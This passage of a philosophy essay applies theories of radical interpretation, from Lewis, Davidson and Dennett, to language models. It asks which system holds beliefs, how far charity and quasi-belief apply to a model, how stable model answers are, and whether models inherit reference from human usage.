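In *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974), an interpreter knows every physical fact about a speaker called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts she has to work out his beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences.

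Nobody could have all this information, but Lewis didn't think that mattered, because he was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out. He assumed that two people who were physically alike in every respect, including their histories, could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

Lewis took his constraints from common sense, from the platitudes that everyone relies on about how beliefs and desires connect with what people perceive, say and do. One of them uses the idea of *expected utility*, which is the average value to the agent of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. He listed six:

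- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, which in practice means what we think we would have believed and desired in his place.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does, so that no available alternative has a higher expected utility.
- Truthfulness: Karl follows a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to say it only when one is, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
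- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- Manifestation: Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to hide them.
- Triangle: Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Under Lewis's version of charity, if Karl has had misleading evidence, the interpreter should attribute to him the errors that we would have made with the same evidence. Lewis suggested that the same way of learning from experience should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. Likewise, the same basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his beliefs.

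Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about where to begin. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating speech as just more behaviour, and only then to work out what Karl's words mean. He thought Davidson relied too much on language to reveal beliefs and too little on what people do without speaking. If so, Davidson's problem might have many solutions even though the larger problem has only one, or close to it.

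Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, warns against treating the 1974 paper as Lewis's settled view. Lewis later called it too behaviouristic and too focused on the individual. Elliott attributes to Lewis a view that goes back in outline to his first publication, in 1966. On this view, beliefs are inner physical states, and a state counts as a certain belief because of its typical causes and effects in creatures of that kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, illustrates this with a pocket calculator. Suppose that in one model a certain hardware state normally stores a particular number in register 17. Lewis thought that a faulty calculator in that state would still have the number in the register, even if the state did something odd there. Likewise, Karl might be in the state that plays the role of believing oneself a fool in most people. He would then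 believe that he is a fool, even if nothing in his behaviour suggested it.

This separates Lewis from *interpretivism* as philosophers usually understand it, the view that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it. Elliott thinks that Davidson held such a view, and that Lewis used the principles of interpretation only to set out common-sense claims about the causes and effects of beliefs.

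Lewis expected some indeterminacy. He granted Quine's point that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not fix what the individual words refer to. He also accepted that if no interpretation satisfied every constraint perfectly, several compromises might be equally good, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or wants. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

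Lewis called this a "credo", and it is better read as one. No counterexample could refute it, because he would respond to each one by looking for another constraint. It would be more persuasive if the missing constraints turned out to be ones people already use to interpret each other.

Lewis is more accepting of ties in the postscripts. He says that where the best schemes conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We can then credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the best schemes assign to him or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns to him.

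### Dennett: keep whatever predicts

Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as having beliefs and desires. We predict what a pot on a stove will do from physics, and what an alarm clock will do from what it is for. Neither method works well for a person or an advanced chess computer. For these, Dennett said, we take the *intentional stance* and assume that they are rational agents. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

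Suppose a woman sees her bus pulling in on the other side of the road. If she wants to get home and believes that the bus will leave soon, she ought to hurry, so we predict that she will. If predictions like this keep succeeding, we keep attributing those beliefs and desires to her. According to Dennett, being a believer is just behaving in a way that the intentional stance can predict.

Two sets of beliefs and desires might predict someone's behaviour equally well. Dennett called this a "tie for first" and said that no further evidence could break it. He accepted that one interpretation sometimes turns out to be much better, but advised readers not to count on it. He still held that the behaviour contains real patterns, which the rival interpretations describe differently.

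*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes an objection from Robert Williams, a philosopher who has developed Lewis's approach. He argues that if what a person believes depends on an interpreter's projects, then the interpreter's own attitudes depend on somebody else's, and so on without end. Dennett's partial reply is that a pattern can be predictable even if nobody is trying to predict it, so a woman stranded alone on an island can have beliefs without an interpreter. But this doesn't help when two interpretations predict equally well. Only somebody's purposes could then favour one of them, and Dennett was content to leave the matter there.

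### Why coherence is too weak

All three methods require a speaker's beliefs and desires to fit together and make sense of what she does, which is surprisingly easy to achieve.

One easy way to meet this requirement is to suppose that a woman called Sally always believes she can do only one thing, which is the thing she does. Every act of hers is then the best option available, because it is the only one she believes she has. Elliott, who takes this case from Williams, answers that Sally's evidence counts against this interpretation, because someone who has lived a normal life and learns sensibly from experience would not end up with such beliefs.

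Other twisted interpretations survive that test. Suppose Sally reads a leaflet from a clinic in a distant country and sends $20 to help treat a patient. She will never find out what happened to him. On the ordinary interpretation, she thinks the money will probably cure him, and wants him to be cured. On the twisted one, she thinks it will probably make him worse, and wants him to get worse. (The numbers are invented.)

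| | Ordinary Sally | Twisted Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that her gift will cure him | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence that it will make him worse | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value to her of a cure | +10 | −10 |
| Value to her of his getting worse | −10 | +10 |
| Expected utility of giving | 8 | 8 |

If keeping the money is worth 2 to her either way, then sending it is the rational choice for both.

The trick works for everything she does. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, including all that Sally perceives and does. Let *g* be a function that pairs off the worlds in which she never learns the patient's fate, swapping each world where he recovers with one where he gets worse but her perceptions and actions are the same. It maps every other world to itself. Suppose the ordinary interpretation gives each world *w* a credence *C*(*w*) and a value *V*(*w*). The twisted interpretation gives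 it the credence *C*(*g*(*w*)) and the value *V*(*g*(*w*)).

The expected utility of an act is the average value of the worlds in which Sally has her present evidence and performs that act, weighted by her credence in each world. Since *g* never moves a world into or out of this group, both interpretations average the same numbers with the same weights, in a different order. So twisted Sally has exactly as good a reason for each act as ordinary Sally, whatever evidence she receives. She is also consistent and revises her credences correctly, but she starts out believing that when a clinic she will never hear from again reports cures, its patients are probably getting worse.

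Asking her would not help, because her answers are further behaviour to interpret. If she says "I hope he gets better", an interpreter can take "gets better" to mean *recovers* when she says it about people whose fate she learns, and *gets worse* when she says it about anyone else. Dennett's test of prediction does not distinguish the two interpretations either, since both predict the same acts.

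Elliott quotes Lewis's 1986 remark that fitting the roles of belief and desire can be expected to "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly". Davidson and Lewis would still both reject twisted Sally. Charity demands more than coherence, and an interpreter who looks for what Davidson calls "a lover of the good" will not find one in her. But an interpreter who rejects her on these grounds might be reporting something about Sally or only expressing a personal preference.

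### Lewis's remedy: some properties are more natural

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Suppose that time is the start of 2100. If Sally calls emeralds "green" today, her use of the word so far fits the meaning *grue* as well as the meaning *green*. If she still calls grass "green" in 2101, an interpreter who favours *grue* can say she has started making mistakes.

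Lewis replied in the 1980s that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. Other things being equal, a word refers to the more *natural* candidate, so "green" means *green*. Philosophers often call this *reference magnetism*. It also favours rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. In 1975 Lewis had been less ambitious about a similar choice, between rabbits and rabbit stages. He thought one could write a good grammar using either, and he distrusted any supposedly objective method of choosing between them.

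Naturalness also counts against twisted Sally. Over her whole life, she wants people to recover if she will hear about it and to get worse if she won't. This combination is artificial, even though getting worse is as natural a property as recovering. Lewis gave a similar example of someone who wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. Elliott points out that naturalness was only one of Lewis's tests. Lewis also thought that common sense limits what people can want for its own sake and which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence. He thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible.

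Hilary Putnam had argued that a new constraint could never fix reference, because it would only add more words to our theory, and someone could reinterpret those too. He would say that "natural" needs interpreting as much as "green" does. Lewis has a good answer. If he is right, words refer to natural properties whether or not anyone has said so, just as a magnet attracts iron without anyone describing it. He wasn't proposing to fix reference by adding the sentence "words refer to natural properties" to our theory.

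Two claims still need separate defences. The first is that green things really are more alike than grue things. Lewis took this kind of difference to be a basic fact about the world, and it is easy to agree with him. The second is that a speaker's words and beliefs refer to whichever property is more natural. Elliott explains why Lewis accepted the second claim by comparing belief to temperature. Scales with different units and zero points can reflect equally well which things are hotter than which, so we need something else to single one out. Similarly, the naturalness of contents singles out one interpretation of a speaker's beliefs from the many that fit equally well.

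The comparison makes the remedy look more like a stipulation than Lewis would have wanted. People chose to set zero degrees at the freezing point of water, and the preference for natural properties seems to be a similar choice. Lewis could reply that this preference is part of the common-sense theory that gives "belief" its meaning, so an interpreter who ignored it would not be talking about beliefs. That may be true, but it would be a fact about our word "belief", and it would not show that the twisted interpretation misses anything in Sally.

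Naturalness may also be too coarse a standard for interpreting everyday words. Lewis counted the properties that physics discovers as perfectly natural, and few of the things people talk about come close to that. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* borrows an example from Chomsky. A cup of tea is closer to pure H₂O than the sea is, yet we call what is in the sea "water" and not what is in the cup. Chomsky concluded that what counts as water depends on human interests and concerns, which physics does not measure. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, defended Lewis's proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argued that it has severe limitations.

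### Williams's remedy: beliefs and desires a person has reason to have

Williams (2021) later offered a reason for preferring natural properties. On the account in *Reply to Critics*, the correct interpretation of Sally is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons. This requires more than coherence, because her evidence has to support her beliefs and she has to have some reason to have her desires.

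Suppose Sally has seen many emeralds, all of them green. On the ordinary interpretation, she sensibly concludes that every emerald is green. On the twisted one, she concludes that every emerald is grue, which implies that any emeralds around in 2100 will be blue. That is a poor explanation of what she has seen, because *grue* is not the kind of property that explains anything. This makes her less reasonable, so Williams concludes that the twisted interpretation is wrong. The same standard rules out the interpretation on which Sally treats reports of cures as a sign of harm.

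This improves on Lewis's version because it explains why naturalness should matter to belief. Believers try to explain what they observe, and explanations that use natural properties are better. But the remedy now depends on there being facts about which beliefs are reasonable.

In her reply to Williams's book, Imogen Dickie imagined a world meant to challenge it. Sally notices that red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do. In fact, a demon with a tennis racquet is hitting the balls at whim, regardless of their colour. In that world redness explains no more than a twisted rival would, so Williams seems to lose his reason for saying that Sally is thinking about red balls, even though she is watching a particular ball and plainly thinking about it.

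Williams answers that Sally's conclusion is false but still justified, because it is a good explanation of misleading data. He argues that a way of forming beliefs can justify them if it aims at the truth and is reliable in normal circumstances. He adds that a world is normal only if every property of the explanatory sort explains something in it. The demon's world is therefore abnormal, even for people who have always lived there.

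Most people would agree that Sally's belief is justified, but Williams gets this result by choosing a definition of "normal" that produces it, and he openly works backward from the verdict. A critic could define "normal" differently without overlooking any fact about Sally. The remedy therefore depends on a stipulation here, though a sensible one, and Williams could drop it if he were interested only in worlds like ours.

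In ordinary cases, whether Williams has found a fact depends on what reasonableness is. If some conclusions are better supported than others regardless of what anyone thinks, then twisted Sally differs from ordinary Sally in a way that an interpreter could get wrong. If "reasonable" only means what people like us find reasonable, the interpreter has judged Sally by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis saw this problem with charity in 1974 but was untroubled by it, and asked whether an interpreter would do better to rely on an opinion she doesn't hold.

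His answer is fair, since nobody can judge by standards they reject, but it is less reassuring when the interpreter and speaker have very different needs. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him, and suggests that this is mainly because lions care about different things. A correct interpretation of the lion would have to respect the lion's interests rather than ours. An interpreter who asked only what she would want in the lion's place might well find him unreasonable or attribute her own desires to him.

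## Which system has the beliefs, and whether charity applies to it

Before an interpreter can ask whether a language model's outputs make sense together, she has to decide which of them come from the same believer. Karl and Sally each had one body, so it was clear whose behaviour the interpreter was explaining. A language model may take part in thousands of conversations at once, on computers in several cities, and write as a doctor in one conversation and a pirate in another.

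### The candidates

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to something other than the weights, even though they are the obvious candidate because people usually mean them by "the model". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his reasons for rejecting the weights. The weights are an abstract object, which could exist without ever running on a computer. They stay the same throughout a conversation, whereas a believer can change her mind when she hears news. They also produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

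The hardware is also a poor candidate for the system that has the beliefs, because successive messages in one conversation may go to machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many other conversations at the same time.

Chalmers therefore identifies the believer with a *thread*, a series of model runs in which each run receives the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can continue on a different machine or even a different model, as when a chat service sends an easy question to a fast model and the next, harder question to a slow one.

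Beckmann and Butlin would say that when one model takes over from another, one mind replaces another. As a model processes a text, the computer stores intermediate results for every token and uses them in the calculations for later tokens. In one experiment they describe, the model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activations associated with "rabbit" appeared before the line began, and the line ended with "rabbit". A different model that took over after the words "His hunger" would receive the words without the stored results, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Similarly, a model that took over from the clinical assistant would receive the sentence "This patient has measles" without the processing behind it. This is a good argument if beliefs are inner states, as Lewis thought. Dennett would care only whether the second model went on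 to behave as though it agreed with the sentence.

The other candidates are characters. Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* for a stable set of dispositions, such as the Assistant's, that a model returns to in many contexts. They distinguish personas from roles, which a model plays on request. A model can play Charles Darwin, for example, but they think there is no Darwin persona. Roles can be shallow. The Assistant still refuses harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model that someone has pushed much deeper into the character does not.

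Beckmann and Butlin have some evidence that a persona is more than an observer's way of grouping outputs. They took a long conversation in which a model, Qwen 3 32B, had come to talk as if it were conscious. They then shifted the stored results for the model's own turns by about 15 per cent in the Assistant's direction, without changing the words. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the shift and a "language model" with it. The difference is striking, but it comes from one conversation with one model, and they call the result preliminary.

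*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character emerges in the conversation, where the user helps to sustain it, and does not belong to any particular model.

### Which answers contradict each other

Suppose a doctor gives the clinical assistant the notes on Mr Hall, and it writes "This patient has measles." She then asks it to answer as a physician of 1650 would, and it writes that he has an excess of blood and does not have measles. A colleague pastes the same notes into a new conversation with the same model, and it answers "This patient does not have measles." The number of contradictions here depends on which system has the beliefs.

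| Who has the beliefs | The assistant's answers in the two conversations | The assistant's and the physician's answers in the first conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The Assistant, wherever it appears | Contradiction | Two believers disagree |
| A single conversation | Two believers disagree | Contradiction |
| One character in one conversation | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |

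An interpreter who attributes the beliefs to the weights or the conversation can remove the contradiction in the last column by treating the physician's answer as play-acting. That seems right when the user has just asked for the performance, but it is less convincing if the character has changed gradually over a hundred messages without anyone asking it to.

The bottom row contains no contradictions, but this ought to make an interpreter suspicious, because any output will come out coherent if she can introduce a new believer whenever the answers change. Twisted Sally was coherent because her interpreter could choose any contents he liked, and here the interpreter gets the same result by choosing the subject. In their 2025 manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman guard against this by looking for subjects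 whose behaviour follows from a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. This safeguard is sensible because a believer who lasts for only one sentence doesn't help the interpreter predict the next.

Beckmann and Butlin leave open three candidates, listed in the three lower rows of the table. One is the Assistant, taken as a single mind across all its conversations. This mind can hold contradictory beliefs. If one user credibly reports that the laboratory has confirmed Mr Hall's measles and another credibly reports that it has ruled measles out, it will believe both. They reply that a person can also believe different things at different times, because she has had different experiences. But a person who learns both things can compare them, whereas neither conversation has access to the other. It seems better to say that each conversation has its own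 belief about Mr Hall, while the belief that a virus causes measles belongs to the Assistant generally. An interpreter would then attribute different beliefs to different subjects, and would have to specify the subject each time.

### Whether charity suits a language model

Goldstein and Lederman accept a version of interpretivism, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They apply this to instances of a model in particular conversations. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman think an instance generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants to achieve whatever goals its prompt gives it. An interpreter could therefore predict that the clinical assistant will mention isolating Mr Hall even if nobody asks, because its own diagnosis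 implies that he is contagious and mentioning isolation would help.

Beckmann and Butlin object that some conversations lead a model into a quite different persona without any instruction to adopt it. Predictions that assume the model is helpful and honest would then fail, and an interpreter would do better to first find out which persona is active.

Lewis's rule was to credit Karl with the beliefs we would have had in his place. This rule is hard to apply to the weights. After pre-training, a model given the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet should continue with more of the same. The continuation is false, but the model was trained to produce such continuations, so it shows neither a mistake nor a strange belief. Charity makes more sense for the Assistant because developers train it on people's judgements of its answers, which gives an interpreter a reason to expect it to be right about obvious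 things, at least where those people were right.

Davidson would have wanted more than a reason of this kind, because he thought charity was a requirement for interpreting anyone. On his view, if charity did not suit a model, we should conclude that the model had no beliefs, rather than that it had bizarre ones.

An auditor looking for lies can't begin by assuming, as Goldstein and Lederman do, that the model wants to be honest. She can treat honesty as a hypothesis and see how well it predicts the model's other behaviour, but a single sentence from the model is not enough to test it.

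### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, offer a more direct argument. They start with what any user can observe, such as ChatGPT understanding and answering a question about the capital of France. They then add *Holistic Network Assumptions*, which link one mental capacity to another. On these assumptions, answering a question implies knowing something, knowing it implies believing it, and acting implies having an intention. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Attitude holism usually makes a belief harder to attribute, because many others have to be attributed with it. Cappelen and Dever instead use holism to argue from one seemingly secure attribution to all the rest.

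The starting observation is less secure than it looks. A railway timetable gives the time of the next train but has no knowledge of trains. The argument works only if ChatGPT answers questions as a station clerk does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that language models only pass on human content, as a photocopier does. They show how even a newly generated sentence could inherit its meaning from human writing, but they think the view has trouble with cases where a model refers to something in a way no earlier text did. Such cases would suggest that the model is more like the clerk than the timetable, but an answer about the capital of France is not one of them.

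Cappelen and Dever argue that predicting text does not make ChatGPT only a text predictor, as a common objection claims, just as being a basketball player does not make Michael Jordan *just* a basketball player. They are right, but their reply only leaves open the possibility that ChatGPT has a mind.

Answering a question does not by itself imply knowing the answer. A student who guesses that the capital of France is Lyon has answered the question, and so has one who guesses Paris, but neither knows the answer. Reliably correct answers may imply knowledge, but to establish reliability the interpreter needs many answers from the same subject, and so must again choose whether that subject is the weights, the Assistant or the conversation.

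Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, and no one concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a fair reply to someone who cites a few absurd answers from ChatGPT. But it doesn't show that a system that gives an answer knows it, because a child who makes up an answer doesn't know it.

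Most philosophers would accept that knowing something implies believing it. A possible exception is a nervous student who gives the right date but thinks he is guessing. Some would say that he knows the date without believing it, but the argument depends little on this case.

The bigger difficulty is that the inference can be reversed. If answering requires desires and intentions, a sceptic who is sure that ChatGPT has no desires can conclude that it never answered anything. The assumptions alone give us no reason to prefer the observation that ChatGPT answers questions over the sceptic's claim that it has no desires.

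Cappelen and Dever also speculate that AI systems may have *alien contents*, which humans cannot express or perhaps even grasp. But their argument starts from observations such as that ChatGPT answered that Paris is the capital of France, which already state the content of its answer in English. If its contents might be alien, the argument shows at most that ChatGPT believes something. They could say that a system has both ordinary and alien contents, and there could be evidence for that. Suppose the clinical assistant used "measles" according to a rule that matched no medical concept but let an observer predict its answers about new patients. An alien concept would be a reasonable explanation. Without such a rule, an interpreter could not tell whether the assistant had an alien concept or no concept.

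Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They check whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for belief and desire. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but belief also requires dispositions to act, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether models have them. The answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They say the way models play games suggests real planning but is not conclusive. They also mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about whether our concepts apply to them.

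Goldstein and Levinstein tend to ask about representation in the underlying model and about action in the chatbot built on it. This is reasonable, since the chatbot works by sampling from the model. But belief requires both, so anyone defending the view that models have beliefs still has to show that a single subject represents and acts.

Giving a model more to do strengthens the case for action. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan gives the example of a simple chat agent that is asked whether a pot is full of water but cannot go and look. He thinks caution about the word "belief" becomes gradually less necessary as systems gain cameras and ways of acting on the world. By this measure, a clinical assistant that can order a blood test and use the result to revise its diagnosis is a better candidate for having beliefs than one that only reads notes.

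### Quasi-belief

Chalmers avoids much of this dispute by defining a weaker notion. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes that p. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists offer this condition as a theory of what belief is, and most philosophers reject that theory. Chalmers uses the condition only to define "quasi-belief", so he doesn't have to defend the theory. The clinical assistant can quasi-believe that Mr Hall has measles whether or not it really believes anything or is conscious.

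The definition does not settle which quasi-beliefs a system has, because it leaves open which schemes of interpretation count as "appropriate". If the ordinary and twisted readings of Sally both counted, she would quasi-believe both that her gift will cure the patient and that it will harm him. The definition needs charity, or some other way to choose between interpretations, as much as Davidson's theory did.

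Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that too many systems count as having quasi-beliefs. Chalmers accepts that very simple systems can have them, and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, and that the "quasi-" label obscures this difference. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly objects that interpretivism itself attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

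Applying too easily is a serious fault in a theory of belief, but a much less serious one in a working term like "quasi-belief". The vacuum cleaner has a few quasi-beliefs about floors, while an interpreter of the clinical assistant has to attribute a vast number that work together, about viruses, patients, hospitals and what the user wants. Using one word for both doesn't hide this difference. The danger is that someone will forget how little the term implies, and argue from a quasi-belief that a patient is healthy to a real intention to deceive his doctor.

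For people who think belief is a matter of behaviour, quasi-belief may be no weaker than belief. *And How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* argues that facts about belief depend on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, and on nothing deeper in a system's architecture. If behaviour were enough, many quasi-beliefs would be beliefs, but if consciousness also mattered, the two would still differ.

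Congdon's second objection is that one prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain will at once defend what it has just condemned. He thinks something so easy to displace is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context. But an actor's lines also change when she is given a new part, and we don't conclude that she has no opinions. The strength of the objection depends on whether the model's old answers come back when the role-play ends, and whether they still affect what it does during the role-play, as when the Assistant, playing Voldemort, refuses to help with something harmful. If neither happened, Congdon would have a strong case against treating the Assistant as one lasting believer.

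### How stable the answers are

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a degree of belief estimated from some of a model's responses could predict the rest. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a party game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments turned out. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including a numerical probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

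For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index of how often they rank the true responses in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers estimated the belief from the stated probability alone, the predictions for the best models kept over 90 per cent of this success. But all 16 prompts concern a single yes-or-no question, and a model's stable answers to it may not fit with its outputs on other subjects.

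In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Answers that followed one piece usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but generally less well than they predicted other answers that followed the same piece. The weights therefore account for some of what a model seems to believe about a case, and the individual conversation accounts for a good deal more.

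Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, studied whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a conversation grows longer. Ordinary test questions measure this poorly, because a model may change its answer simply by getting a hard question wrong. They therefore designed multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, and compared the model's later answers with its first choice. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased logical failures, so a model can maintain a belief and still reason badly from it.

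This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that predictability generally rises with capability. Size is only one source of capability, and a model could respond consistently to 16 separate prompts about a patient but still express inconsistent views over a long conversation.

An average can also hide instability across conversations. Suppose a hospital gives Mr Hall's notes to the assistant in 100 new conversations. If it gives the probability of measles as 0.6 every time, the natural interpretation is that the Assistant has a credence of 0.6. If 60 of the answers are 1 and the other 40 are 0, the average is still 0.6, but no answer expresses that credence. An interpreter could say that each conversation has its own firm belief, or that the Assistant has no settled belief about Mr Hall. A nurse who reads only one answer would see appropriate doubt in the first case but unjustified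 certainty in the second.

Whether an interpreter can attribute beliefs to an assistant depends more on why its answers change than on how often they do, so no particular score marks the point where interpretation becomes impossible. An assistant that changes its diagnosis after a blood test is doing what a believer should. If it changes its diagnosis because the user moved a comma, the interpreter has to attribute either a very odd belief about commas or no belief about the patient. She can tolerate many such changes, as people do with one another, as long as enough other answers stay fixed. For example, she can say that the assistant keeps changing its mind about whether Mr Hall has measles only if it consistently treats measles as a contagious disease that causes a fever and a rash. If those answers changed just as freely, she would have no reason to think that its diagnoses were about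 measles.

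## Taking the model's English at face value

When the clinical assistant writes "measles", a reader takes the word to mean what it would mean if she had written it herself. Philosophers call this *homophonic translation*. Its translation manual pairs each of the model's sentences with the same sentence in the reader's own language. The reading of "measles" as any rash departs from this manual, and so does the permutation of diseases that left every sentence with the same truth value.

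Matching spelling does not make this manual correct, even though it is the obvious one for a model that learned from English text. The French word "pain", for example, is spelled like the English word but means bread. A reader needs some further reason to think that the model's words mean the same as hers.

### Quine's bushes

A linguist who asks what "gavagai" refers to can answer only in a language she already speaks. She could then ask what the words of her answer refer to, but she would need another language to answer that, and so on. Quine thought that in practice we end this regress by falling back on our home language and taking its words at face value. We also use the homophonic manual for neighbours who talk as we do, translating each of their words as the same word of ours, because it is easy to use and usually works. If it makes a neighbour sound absurd, we translate the word that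 causes the trouble differently.

The manual can work even if the neighbour is very different inside. In *Word and Object*, Quine compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes clipped into identical elephants. The outlines match, but the twigs and branches inside differ from bush to bush. A man who can't tell red from green may learn to call mostly the right things "red" by relying on other cues, and the people who correct him care only whether he gets the word right.

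A language model is an extreme case of similar speech coming from different inner workings, since training has made its text resemble English but the system producing it is very unlike a brain. The training also differs from a child's. People correct a child's use of "red" in front of red things, while pre-training corrects a text-only model against more text. If nobody has written about a certain borderline kind of rash, nothing in the training text directly shows the model whether to call it measles.

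Homophonic translation can also hide differences in meaning. Darmstadter describes how, on Quine's view, two groups could understand the same language differently without noticing. Each would think the other held different beliefs. An interpreter who always takes a model's English at face value will likewise describe any odd use of a word as an odd belief.

Quine would not see this as a mistake, because he thought there was no fact about reference for the interpreter to get wrong. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact will want a better reason than convenience for using the homophonic manual.

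### Words with a history

One comes from *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, history or community, so two people could be internally alike and still mean different things. Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed it in the 1970s.

Kripke's version concerns names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from person to person. Someone at the far end of the chain can use "Feynman" to refer to Richard Feynman even if she knows nothing that distinguishes him from other physicists.

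Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, he has said something false. His word "beech" refers to beeches because he leaves it to experts to say which trees those are. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about what they called "water". Yet our word referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because each group had used the word for the liquid on its own planet.

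Burge extended the idea to beliefs. He imagined a man with arthritis who tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the doctor corrects him, and he accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the man had held a false belief about arthritis. In a community that used the word more broadly, a man with the same body and habits would have had a different belief, which might have been true.

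Under externalism, an interpreter can choose between the two readings of "measles". If the clinical assistant uses the word for every rash but got it from English speakers and defers to them, the assistant means measles and is often wrong about who has the disease.

### Whether a model inherits the history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this argument to language models. They imagine ants leaving a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke, who has just read that sentence in a very short article, sends it to a friend. The proof was Kurt Gödel's, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone.

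Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference arises because Luke learned the name "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself, and the ants did not.

A model could learn the word from the same article. Sceptics object that models receive only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings already have a history of use that connects them to things in the world, whether or not a model can detect that history. They think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words.

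Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether models belong to our speech community. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", models should be able to qualify, since they are best at learning connections between words. Membership might also require an intention. Luke can't need the intention to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because his word would then refer to Gödel. But he may still need an implicit intention to use the word as others do, of the kind we readily attribute to small children. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

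The final example is a man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brain activity into replies. If he became fluent, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation alone does not prevent reference, but it doesn't help with the question about intention, because Izzy is human and we assume he has intentions.

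### Training in place of baptism

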